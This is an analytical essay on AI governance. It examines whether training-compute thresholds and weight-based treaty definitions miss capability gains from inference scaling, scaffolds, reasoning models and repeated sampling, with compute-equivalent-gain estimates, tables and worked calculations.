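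## The case that a weight-based definition misses capability growth

Scher and colleagues treat a breakthrough in the use of inference as a future possibility. Their critics think it arrived with the first reasoning models in late 2024, and that rules about training have tracked capability less and less well since then. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing inference, describes an emerging view that training-compute thresholds still work as a first filter but aren't enough on their own.

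Most of these critics attack compute thresholds, such as the European figure of 10²⁵ FLOP, rather than the definition of training. A threshold fails if a dangerous model took too little compute to reach it, while a weight-based definition fails if the dangerous capability came from something other than a change to the weights. Some of the best-known evidence shows only that a threshold was too high.

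### More inference for each answer

Toby Ord separates inference at deployment, when a model answers users, from inference during training, when a model produces material for its successor to learn from. For deployment, Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb, where an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

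If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that the draft agreement allows, is run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute, it gains the equivalent of 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute (0.7 for each of the four tenfold increases). It then performs roughly like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, which is above every threshold now in law.

A company could not afford to use 10,000 times more inference for every customer, but that much is affordable for a few questions. Ord assumes that a model of GPT-4's class learns from about 10 trillion tokens and gives answers of about 1,000 tokens. Using 10,000 times as many tokens on one answer would take 10 million, a millionth of the number used in training. Someone who needs only a handful of answers, for example about chemical or biological weapons, can therefore afford to use far more inference on each one.

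The model also has to make use of the extra tokens. Ord acknowledges that many techniques reach a plateau, beyond which more inference doesn't help. He expected developers to push these plateaus further out, and pointed to OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. This comparison is weak support because OpenAI trained the two models differently. The figures in the reply MIRI published imply an exchange rate of 0.7 to 0.9, close to Ord's. The two sides disagree about how far that rate holds before the plateau.

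Ord also objects to the obvious fix of counting inference towards the threshold, because thresholds are a way to regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". If the same weights are harmless at one inference setting and dangerous at another, a rule that counts inference has to depend on how each user runs the model.

Ord softened his conclusion within the year. In February 2025, he wrote that rapid growth of inference at deployment would "derail the current paradigm" of governance by training compute, under a heading that began "Breaking the strategy". The October version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), says that it would "potentially undermine" such measures, and the heading became "Complicate the strategy". Ord kept the example of the 10²⁴ model but added a reason to keep thresholds. Models with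 a lot of training compute also benefit from longer reasoning, so the most capable systems will probably still be the ones that took the most compute to train.

Unlike gains from training, gains from inference require extra computation for every task. If each task needs a hundred times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once, which limits the immediate effect of a new model. But a company can spread inference over many sites, so a government that watches the largest data centres will see less of it than it would of training.

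### Training on the results

When inference is used during training, the gain ends up in the weights. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind described in 2017. It started with an untrained network that suggested moves without looking ahead. A search procedure ran the network thousands of times to explore possible continuations, and the two together played much better than the network alone. DeepMind had this combination play 25,000 games against itself, trained the network to predict the moves that the search had favoured, and repeated the cycle with the improved network.

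Within three days the program beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to none. After 40 days its rating was 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. Without search its rating was still 3,055, about the level of a human professional, so the weights now held skill that had first required search.

In a language model, long reasoning would replace the search. A weight-based definition covers the step in which the developer trains the network. But the draft agreement, unlike European law, doesn't count the inference used to find the better answers. Even in Europe, Ord notes, a provider's duties begin only when it places the model on the market. A company could run many cycles internally before any regulator learnt how capable its best model had become.

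Nobody knows whether the loop works for general-purpose models. In Go, the clear winner of each game provides a reliable training signal, but most questions have no such check. Ord lists other ways the loop could stall, such as needing a larger model at each step. He also saw the lack of any known success with language models by October 2025 as a reason for doubt.

### Evaluations that go out of date

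Ord's examples reflect a more general problem, which Caparelli Piochi states in *The Inference Gap*, a poster for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. A model's capability depends jointly on its weights and its inference configuration: how long it may reason, how many answers it samples and how software searches among them. Training compute therefore can't serve as a proxy for both the weights and the configuration.

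Suppose a developer tests a model before release with a fixed reasoning budget and finds nothing alarming. Six months later, a customer raises the budget. The old result no longer describes the system in use, but a weight-based rule gives no reason for a new test because the weights are the same. The difference in capability can be large. According to Caparelli Piochi, smaller models with extended reasoning can outperform models fourteen times their size running at standard settings. Auditors also may not be able to see what the extra reasoning does. *The Inference Gap* points out that some companies hide the chain of thought, and that a visible one doesn't reliably reflect how the model reached its answer.

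A weight-based definition misses even more when a model is used as an agent. Caparelli Piochi imagines a cybersecurity agent built on a model that is below the training threshold and, when tested alone, scores below the level for concern. With a web connection and the ability to run code, the same model can map a target, try out attacks and look up newly disclosed vulnerabilities.

He adds that agents call their models hundreds of times per task, and that total inference compute can far exceed training compute. That can only be true over an enormous number of tasks. For a model the size of GPT-3, a task with 500 calls of 100,000 tokens each takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the model's training compute. This is worse for a regulator, since a single dangerous task may use too little compute for anyone to notice.

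### What DeepSeek-R1 shows

Caparelli Piochi's main example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. He puts its training compute at about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and notes that it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. In his view, extended inference brought a model trained with less compute than the threshold to frontier performance.

DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to teach R1 to reason at length. That training changed the weights, so a weight-based definition covers it, and the example doesn't support an objection to such definitions. R1 fell outside the European presumption because the threshold was nearly three times R1's training compute. The draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have banned a run of that size. The comparison with o1 is also between two reasoning models, so it can't show how much capability a model gains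 from reasoning longer with its weights fixed.

A developer that already owns a strong base model is harder to regulate. DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If V3 had existed before the agreement took effect, only the added training would have counted, against the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP. Subtracting V3's total from R1's gives 5 × 10²³, which is over the limit, but both totals are too rough for the difference to be reliable. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that preparing a model for longer reasoning can take very little training data and compute. A developer that used compute sparingly might keep this training under 10²³ FLOP, or under 10²², where it needs no approval. Any later gain from letting the model reason for longer would then fall outside the limits.

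*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and GovAI, cites a better example of this problem. In recursive self-aggregation, a model repeatedly combines its own candidate answers into improved ones. This technique brought a version of Qwen3 with only 4 billion weights level with larger reasoning models such as o3-mini. The improvement came at inference, so a weight-based definition would miss it.

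### Who can improve a finished model

Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model from scratch. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the compute used to train GPT-4 cost around $50 million. Prompting and scaffolds require no training compute, and although some of the methods they surveyed make each answer about a hundred times more expensive, the cost to a single user is still very small. Far more people can therefore improve a frontier model than can train one, and some will do it in ways its developer didn't anticipate. A government that monitors large clusters of chips would not detect these people. However, Davidson and colleagues estimated only the cost of compute, and skilled engineers can take a long time to build a good scaffold.

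Improvements that do change weights can also fall below the compute threshold for regulation. The draft agreement begins to require approval at 10²² FLOP, which is 0.1% of the compute used to train a 10²⁵ FLOP model. Fine-tuning that model with 0.01% of its original compute, the share that WebGPT needed, would take 10²¹ FLOP, which needs no approval.

Scaffolds are also easy to copy. A company can secure its weights, but once a scaffold's design is public, anyone with access to a suitable model can use it. Goemans and colleagues mention Big Sleep, a Google system that gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. They also cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built an elaborate scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code in autumn 2025 and used it for espionage. Google and state-backed groups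 have ample resources, so the outside teams that have built their own systems for finding vulnerabilities are better evidence that smaller actors can do this work.

Developers cannot test some improvements. A government could connect a model to classified weapons research or to a private stock of undisclosed software flaws. The developer has neither, so it can learn little from its pre-release evaluation about what the combination could do.

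Supporters of training limits can reply that the underlying model still limits how capable a system can become. Goemans and colleagues concede that many of the most impressive demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. They answer that as the capabilities available to everyone improve, more people can do serious harm, even if the maximum capability stays the same. That is a good answer if the worry is misuse. It is a weaker objection to the draft agreement, whose main purpose is to keep the maximum from rising. Goemans and colleagues also want to supplement rules about models, not replace them.

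### If pre-training stops driving progress

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) examines what would happen to regulation if larger pre-training runs stopped being the main route to better AI. Caputo wrote it in early 2025, when several companies had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large runs and some researchers blamed a shortage of good text. He uses "pretraining frontier" to mean the highest capability companies can reach by scaling up pre-training alone with the resources they have.

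If the leading companies got stuck at that frontier, they would need fewer chips for training, so chips would become cheaper and new companies could afford to catch up. Regulators would lose both their rough forecast of what a training run will produce and their short list of companies to watch. Caputo suspects that the European system already depends on such a list. Officials can't evaluate the capabilities of every general-purpose model, so in practice they use the compute threshold to decide which ones to examine.

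His argument is conditional, because existing rules would keep working if AI progress stalled altogether or if a breakthrough made larger pre-training runs worthwhile again. He also allows that progress through inference could favour the companies that already own the most chips, which would preserve the short list.

If reinforcement learning replaces pre-training as the main source of progress, rules aimed at huge pre-training runs become weaker, but a weight-based definition still applies because reinforcement learning changes weights. The definition does not cover progress that comes from longer reasoning, tools and scaffolds instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes growth in both further training and inference, so Caputo's scenario applies only in part.

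Caputo has no easy substitute for a weight-based definition. A regulator could count all compute, including inference, and have cloud companies report unusually heavy use. He accepts that this would be more intrusive, because someone would have to find out what the compute was for, and that it might fail if dangerous uses need no more compute than harmless ones. Scher and colleagues make much the same point in defence of their own approach.

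### Can existing models speed up AI research?

The draft agreement lets people use existing models partly because Scher and colleagues judged, in August 2025, that such use would not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. That judgement matters because a company could surround a frozen model with tools and memory, run thousands of copies, and set them to work on training methods. If the copies found a method that needs a tenth of the compute, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce what used to take 10²⁵, without anyone exceeding a compute limit. Article VIII would restrict this research, but an inspector would have to read the model's output to discover it.

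Caputo suggested that sufficiently automated research would come to resemble scaling, with companies using compute to produce innovations at a fairly predictable rate. He thought companies such as OpenAI were probably already trying to automate more of their research, and noted that the early reasoning models seemed particularly strong at coding.

Judging whether this is happening requires separating the share of research that AI does from the overall speed of research. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go at most a third faster. To double the speed, AI would have to take over at least half the work. A company could therefore truthfully report that its models do a large part of its research even though its overall progress had barely changed.

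Even a modest acceleration would matter to a treaty with fixed limits. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in required compute. If that decline went a third faster, required compute would fall by a factor of about 4.3 each year, and at double speed it would fall by a factor of nine. Governments would then have to lower the limits faster to keep the same margin of safety.

The judgement of August 2025 could become wrong even for the models that existed then, because a better scaffold might turn a poor research assistant into a useful one without any training run. Governments would need to test the models now in use on research tasks before relying on that judgement, with the best available scaffolds and generous reasoning budgets. Davidson and colleagues recommend treating the results as a lower bound on the models' capability, since someone may find a better method after the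 test.

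## Gains expressed as a multiple of training compute

How far frozen-weight methods undermine a limit on training depends partly on how much they improve a model. Benchmark scores are a poor way to compare these improvements, because a ten-point gain on a maths test may be larger or smaller than a ten-point gain on a trivia test. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert each improvement into the extra training compute that would have produced it, which they call the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). The draft agreement also sets its limits in training compute, so a CEG seems to show how far a method could carry a model past them.

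### How the calculation works

The calculation has four steps:

1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with compute C, and measure its score on a benchmark.
2. Measure the score of a model trained with the same compute when it uses the method.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that an efficiently trained model would need to reach the second score without the method.
4. Divide C′ by C.

CEG = C′ / C

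A CEG of 5 means that the method improved the score as much as training with five times the compute would have done.

One of their cases concerns LATS (Language Agent Tree Search), a scaffold in which the model tries several next steps, tests them by running its code, reflects on the failures and continues from the most promising attempt. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (Lifland, Becker and Campos, 2024), compiled for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, gives scores on HumanEval, the 164 programming problems on which Chen and colleagues tested Codex. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solved 48.1% of them alone and 86.9% with LATS. GPT-3.5 took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train (C). GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and with a basic prompt it scored lower than GPT-3.5 did with LATS, so C′ must be more than 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the CEG more than 10.

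A precise value of C′ would require a series of models that differ only in training compute. Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than running experiments. They looked for cases where a smaller model with a method beat a larger model without it. Such a case shows that C′ is larger than the larger model's training compute but not by how much, so most of their values are lower bounds. Lifland and colleagues fitted a curve to the HumanEval scores of eleven unassisted models and estimated that the gain from LATS was equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 20.

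These lower bounds are not especially cautious. OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Four papers reported GPT-4's unassisted score as 67%, 80%, 82% and 87%, and if the last is right, GPT-3.5 with LATS did not beat GPT-4. When a benchmark allowed several comparisons, Davidson and colleagues usually kept the one with the highest CEG.

### Gains with and without training

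Only five of the 16 entries in their survey involve no training. They found too little data to calculate a CEG for two of the five: Tree of Thoughts, which searches through alternative lines of reasoning, and Parsel, which splits a programming task into small functions and tests combinations of them. That leaves three measured gains for frozen weights, compared with eleven that involved training. The table lists the three and a selection of the rest.

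| Method | CEG | Training needed, as a share of original compute | Inference cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights unchanged** | | | |
| Solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests; about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 |
| Chain of thought | More than 9 on several reasoning tests | None | Up to 10 |
| LATS | More than 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80 |
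| **Weights changed, or another model trained** | | | |
| Toolformer | More than 20 on facts, maths and dates; none in translation | 0.1% | 1 |
| WebGPT | More than 13 on answering questions | 0.01% | 1 |
| Retrieval added by fine-tuning | More than 43 on one text collection; almost none on two others | Under 3.3% | Under 1.1 |
| Verifier choosing among 100 answers | More than 26 on maths problems | 0.05% | 200 |
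| Verifier trained on each reasoning step | About 8 more than an ordinary verifier | 0.001% | 1 |

In their online summary, Davidson and colleagues report gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute, at less than 1% of the cost. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gave policymakers a shorter version of this finding, that the enhancements improve a model about as much as five times more pre-training would. Most of the numbers behind both summaries come from fine-tuning.

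Some of the fine-tuned results are also weak evidence of how much the tool itself helps. For WebGPT, the value of 13 comes from a comparison in which training on eight times as many web-browsing demonstrations helped more than increasing the model from 13 billion to 175 billion weights. This value reflects the benefit of more training on how to browse, and a frozen model with a browser wouldn't necessarily improve as much.

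The three frozen-weight values are best cases. On SuperGLUE, a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights beat the full version when only the smaller one was given solved examples. Both versions learned from the same amount of text, so the full version, which is 26 times larger, took 26 times as much compute to train. On a test of everyday physics and another of questions in conversation, giving examples was equivalent to only about 2 times as much training compute. Lifland and colleagues found eight more values for this method. Six were between 1 and 2, and two were above 200.

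For chain of thought, the main comparison is between two sizes of Google's PaLM. Writing out its reasoning improved the 62-billion-weight version's score on grade-school maths more than scaling up to 540 billion weights did. Google trained both on 780 billion tokens, so at 6 FLOP per weight per token the smaller took 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP and the larger 2.5 × 10²⁴, about nine times as much. But that was too little text for a model of the larger size. By a rule of thumb that Davidson and colleagues use elsewhere, 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP is best used to train a much smaller network on about 3.2 trillion tokens. A model with a better balance of size and training text would have matched the smaller PaLM's chain-of-thought score with less compute, so the factor of nine is too high.

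Davidson and colleagues checked this with newer models that they expected to be better trained. On seven of eight benchmarks, the CEG of chain of thought fell to between 1.2 and 2. On the eighth, a set of algebra questions, the calculation gave a meaningless 0.05 because the larger model scored worse than the smaller one. The newer benchmarks involved less maths than the originals, which explains part of the drop. Lifland and colleagues calculated a gain of 1.4 to 2 on five benchmarks from taking a majority vote over many answers, which also needs no training.

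A few frozen-weight gains are much larger. AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, writes many candidate programs and submits a few of them. A version with 300 million weights that wrote a million candidates beat a version with 9 billion weights that wrote a thousand. The larger version took about 100 times as much compute to train, so writing a thousand times as many candidates had a CEG above 100. AlphaCode submitted only programs that passed example tests, and most tasks don't come with such tests.

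The headline range of 5 to 20 is therefore not typical for frozen weights. For the models of 2020 to 2023, a factor of 1 to 3 is a better guess on ordinary question-answering. Factors near 10 and above appeared mainly on problems with many steps or with answers a program can check. They also tended to require a lot of inference compute. The developers of LATS told Lifland and colleagues that it multiplies inference compute by about 168 on HumanEval, which is twice the figure in the survey.

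### When a high CEG means little

The value of C′ depends on how quickly the benchmark score rises with training compute. If extra training barely raises the score, even a small improvement from a prompt corresponds to an enormous amount of compute. A high CEG can therefore mean that a method works very well, or only that extra training does little to improve performance on that benchmark.

On HotpotQA, the CEG estimate is very sensitive to the score gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 scored 15 points higher with about ten times the training compute. LATS scored 71% and the ReAct set-up 32%, a difference of 39 points. If each 15 points requires another tenfold increase in compute, the CEG is 10^(39/15), or about 400. If GPT-4 had led by 20 points, the CEG would be about 90, and with a lead of 10 points it would be about 8,000. Davidson and colleagues call their figure very uncertain and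 leave it out of their main table.

Researchers also choose which results to publish. They tend to test a new prompting method where it works, and are more likely to compare it with a larger model if the comparison is flattering. In two of the survey's cases, the models being compared came from different developers. Toolformer builds on an open model trained with 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, and its factor of 20 comes from beating GPT-3, which was trained with 3.1 × 10²³. Differences in training text could account for some of the gap in performance.

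Davidson and colleagues think their estimates are informative in aggregate, though they have little confidence in individual ones. That is reasonable for random errors, which tend to cancel out. But selective publication and poorly trained large models both push the estimates up, and averaging doesn't remove that bias.

### The estimate for reasoning models

Reasoning models appeared after the survey. In August 2025, researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, estimated these models' gain in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the training compute and scores of OpenAI's GPT models. They then found the point on the curve that matched a reasoning model's score, and divided the compute at that point by the compute of the model they believed the reasoning model was built from.

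This gave o1, at its high setting, a CEG of about 9 over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Across three science and maths benchmarks and several pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors.

Only part of that gain came without changing the weights. Epoch AI estimated how much using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended reasoning. It assumed that this model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, compared the older model with the newer one at both settings, and attributed roughly half the gain to training and half to extended reasoning. Because the two factors multiply, splitting a factor of 10 evenly gives about 3 for each, and only the factor of 3 from extended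 reasoning came without changing the weights.

The split between gains from training and gains from extended reasoning isn't clean. Even with extended reasoning switched off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so longer answers may explain some of the gain credited to training. With extended reasoning on, its output grew by another factor of 10 to 20. But training had taught the model to use those extra tokens, and the older model might have gained little from the same number.

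A gain equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute looks smaller when expressed as a benchmark score. Among models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, Epoch AI found that accuracy on GPQA Diamond rises by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training compute. At that rate, a threefold increase would raise accuracy by about 6 points.

Epoch AI also compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on a wider range of benchmarks. The reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks and improved by more than 5 points on most of the others. One weak case was guessing where a photograph was taken. Most benchmarks have short answers that are easy to check, which is where reasoning models do best, so the gain on everyday work could be smaller. The fitted curve also doesn't account for other advances in training over the same period, which may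 make the estimate for reasoning too low.

In his reply to Ord, published by MIRI, Ruiloba Portilla quotes the factor of 10 without saying how much of the gain comes from training. This matters for a treaty because the post-training limit applies only to that part.

### Adding the gains together

Developers usually combine methods. If prompting, scaffolds and selection each gave a CEG of 5 and the gains multiplied, the combined CEG would be 125. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the real figure is much lower because the gains from methods that help with the same task overlap, but few papers report results for methods both separately and together.

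Lifland and colleagues tried to estimate the total anyway. They wanted to know how much more capable a published or stolen model becomes as people keep improving what they build around it. They started from the survey's values, added some of their own, and lowered many to fit an imagined average task. Chain of thought went from more than 9 to about 3. They then sorted the methods into five groups and combined the groups with this formula:

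total CEG = C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × C₃^0.216 × C₄^0.13

C₀ is the gain from the strongest group, C₁ from the next strongest, and so on. Each exponent is 0.6 times the one before, so weaker groups add less. The 0.6 is a guess about how well the groups combine, and a value of 1 would mean that the gains multiply in full. The total grew about tenfold per year with 0.6, and by a factor of 4 to 40 with other values that Lifland and colleagues considered defensible. They ask readers not to take the number too seriously.

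Their own figures give good reason for that. By October 2023, the gains in the five groups had reached 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16, which the formula turns into a total of about 45,000. Yet Lifland and colleagues consider it practically impossible for such methods to bring GPT-2, a 2019 model, up to GPT-4's level at competitive programming, a gap they put at a little under 10,000. Prompting and scaffolds, the two groups that need no training, had gains of 45 and 44, which the same formula combines into about 440, or from 140 to 930 depending on the constant.

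The estimates also don't hold inference compute constant. Later scaffolds generally used more compute per answer than earlier ones, which accounts for part of the apparent progress. Lifland and colleagues concluded that CEG has serious flaws as a measure, especially over long periods. They recommended running experiments with a fixed model and tracking its scores directly.

### Converting a gain into treaty terms

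Suppose a developer trains a new model with 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft agreement's limit, and then applies a frozen-weight method with a CEG of 9 on some benchmark. On that benchmark, the model matches one trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP that doesn't use the method. Scher and colleagues assume that the required compute falls threefold each year. At that rate, two years of progress would also give a factor of 3² = 9, and any CEG is equivalent to log(CEG) / log(3) years of progress.

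The result depends heavily on the yearly rate. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least training compute any model has needed to reach a given score on a broad index, and estimates that it falls by a factor of about 60 a year. That estimate relies on subjective weights for different levels of capability. The index also covers reasoning models, so longer reasoning may account for part of the estimated decline, in which case the conversion would count the same gain twice.

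| CEG | Training compute matched by a model at the 10²⁴ limit | Equivalent progress at 3 times a year | Equivalent progress at 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 4 months | 1 month |
| 3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 1 year | 3 months |
| 9 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 2 years | 6 months |
| 26 | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 3 years | 10 months |

If negotiators set a treaty's limit by looking at models in normal use, these figures overstate how much safety margin the treaty would lose. People already prompt those models well and let them reason, so the limit would already reflect much of the gain. Only improvements discovered later would use up the margin. But the draft agreement leaves larger existing models in use. With a CEG of 9, GPT-4 would match a model trained with 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP on that benchmark, and a limit on new training runs wouldn't prevent that gain.

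A gain measured at one scale also may not hold at another. Gains from training methods have the same problem, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the CEG as a function of compute instead of a single number. The three frozen-weight values in the survey come from models trained with about 10²², 3 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so only the last is close to the treaty limit.

This affects where a regulator should put a limit. A method might have a CEG of 3 for a model trained with 10²³ FLOP and 9 for one trained with 10²⁴. To keep every model that uses the method below the level of an ordinary 10²⁴ model, a regulator might divide the limit by 9. That would be stricter than necessary, because smaller models gain less. If the gain rises steadily between the two scales, dividing the limit by 4.4, to about 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP, would be enough.

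The larger problem is that the conversion holds for only one benchmark at a time. More training compute improves a model at almost everything, while a prompt or a scaffold mainly helps with the tasks it suits. A model with a CEG of 9 in maths and 1 in translation is not equivalent overall to any model trained with more compute. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that newer systems also improve unevenly, with substantial gains from using more tokens that vary sharply in size between benchmarks. Saying that a method is worth "two years of progress" is therefore misleading unless the benchmark closely resembles the capability that worries the regulator.

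For some tasks, C′ doesn't exist, because no amount of training compute would produce the same gain. Davidson and colleagues describe an agent built from several copies of GPT-4 that searched the web, wrote code for a laboratory robot and synthesised several chemicals. A language model with no connection to equipment can't synthesise chemicals, however long its developer trains it.

The same can happen in pure reasoning tasks. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports experiments in which models trained to do alone what other models of the same size did inside a scaffold still performed worse. Larger models, longer chains of thought or simpler scaffolds narrowed the gap and sometimes closed it. The paper also proves, under an unproven assumption from complexity theory, that a scaffold running a search procedure can solve problems that no model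 limited to a short chain of thought can solve. A regulator who counted only gains with a measurable CEG would leave out these cases, including the agent that can run a chemistry experiment.

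## Longer reasoning and repeated attempts by the same model

The simplest way to get better results from a frozen model is to run it for longer. A user can let the model write more before it answers, or have it answer many times and keep one of the answers. Both methods work better on models whose training prepared them for such use.

### How written reasoning adds computation

A language model makes one pass through its layers for each token. For a model with 100 billion weights, each pass takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, however hard the token is to get right. If the next token has to be the answer to a difficult sum, the model has only one pass to compute it.

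Written reasoning removes that limit. A model asked for 47 × 86 can first write that 47 × 80 is 3,760, then that 47 × 6 is 282. Both results are now part of its input, so the model only has to add them to get 4,042. A thousand tokens of reasoning give the model a thousand extra passes, each of which can use what the earlier ones produced. Theorists have proved that some problems need such intermediate steps. Mistakes also carry forward, so if the model writes that 47 × 6 is 292, the final sum will be wrong too.

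Early users triggered this reasoning with worked examples, which someone had to write for each kind of task. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues found that the sentence "Let's think step by step" was often enough to trigger it. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), adding this sentence improved results on many benchmarks, though often by less than examples written for the task, and at first it helped only large models.

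### Choosing among several answers

When a model answers the same prompt several times, the user needs a way to choose among the answers. A majority vote requires no judge, but the right answer has to be more common than any single wrong one. If a model gets a question right 40% of the time and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, a vote over a hundred attempts will almost always be right. If the model is right 20% of the time and makes the same mistake 30% of the time, adding more attempts makes the vote more likely to select that mistake.

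In best-of-n selection, the software keeps whichever of n answers a verifier (a test program or a trained model) scores highest.

Tree search uses the verifier on unfinished answers. In one version, called beam search, the model writes 16 possible first steps and the verifier scores them. The software keeps the best four, and the model writes four continuations of each, for 16 again. This repeats until the solutions are complete. The method spends more computation on promising beginnings, but if the verifier misjudges an early step, all the later steps may build on a mistake.

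### When another attempt helps

If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

because (1 − p)^k is the chance that every attempt fails.

| Success rate of one attempt | Coverage after 10 attempts | After 100 | After 10,000 | Attempts for 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Almost 100% | 29 |
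| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% | 299 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 63% | About 30,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Never |

Repeated attempts can make a very unreliable model reliable on a task, provided p, its chance of success on each attempt, is above zero. An average score doesn't show whether p is above zero for every task. Two models can both score 10% on a benchmark, one by solving every task a tenth of the time and the other by always solving the same tenth of the tasks. With ten attempts per task, the first model solves about 65% of the tasks at least once, while the second still solves 10%.

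Someone also has to recognise the correct answer, which gets harder as successes become rarer. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If the model succeeds on 10% of attempts, about 92% of the accepted answers are right, but if it succeeds on 0.1% of attempts, only about 9% are.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem without changing their weights. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults in open-source software, an open model from DeepSeek fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with a single attempt. On programming-contest problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000.

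On the same contest problems, all eight models in the Pythia family failed every time. The true success rate p could still have been as high as about 0.03%, which is compatible with 10,000 failures in a row, but that is too low to be of practical use.

The experiment also showed how much the benefit of repeated attempts depends on recognising the correct answer. On a set of competition maths problems, raising the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 increased the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 82.9% to 98.4%. Brown and colleagues then tried to pick out the correct answers by majority vote and with a trained scoring model. Over the same range, the method that improved most raised the share of problems answered correctly from 40.5% to only 41.4%. Some of the coverage may come from lucky guesses, because the answers are short. However, the researchers read 105 chains of thought behind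 correct answers to easier problems and judged more than 90% of them sound.

For newer models, repetition is often less useful than one long attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared the two approaches using six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The researchers gave each model a fixed number of tokens, either for one attempt or divided among ten. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, dividing the tokens raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer from 42% to 61%. The rise was about 3 percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, and FrontierMath, a set of expert-level maths problems. Newer models gained less from dividing the tokens on all five benchmarks, and three of them did worse on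 FrontierMath when the tokens were divided. A long attempt already includes retries, since the model can test its work, find a mistake and start again.

Separate attempts can still be faster than longer reasoning, because they can run side by side. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that, for one open model on competition maths, longer reasoning used fewer tokens than majority voting, but voting could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster.

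### Using inference to replace a larger model

The best-known comparison between inference and model size comes from Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. They tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 competition maths problems for secondary-school students, and sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts. They also fine-tuned PaLM 2 models to revise wrong answers and to score solution steps, so their results combine extra inference with some extra training and overstate what the original weights could do alone.

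Beam search helped most on problems of medium to high difficulty. On easy problems, more searching made the results worse because it found answers that the verifier overrated, such as solutions padded with repetitive steps. No method made much progress on the hardest fifth of the problems.

Snell and colleagues then compared the small model with one about 14 times larger. Training the larger model on the same text costs 14 times as much, and so does each token it writes. A developer who keeps the small model can spend the savings on inference. The total compute is equal when the small model's inference grows by a factor of

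m = M + 3(M − 1) × T / U

Here M is the size ratio, T is the number of tokens in the training text, and U is the number of tokens the model would normally generate over its lifetime. The 3 appears because training takes three times as much computation per token as inference.

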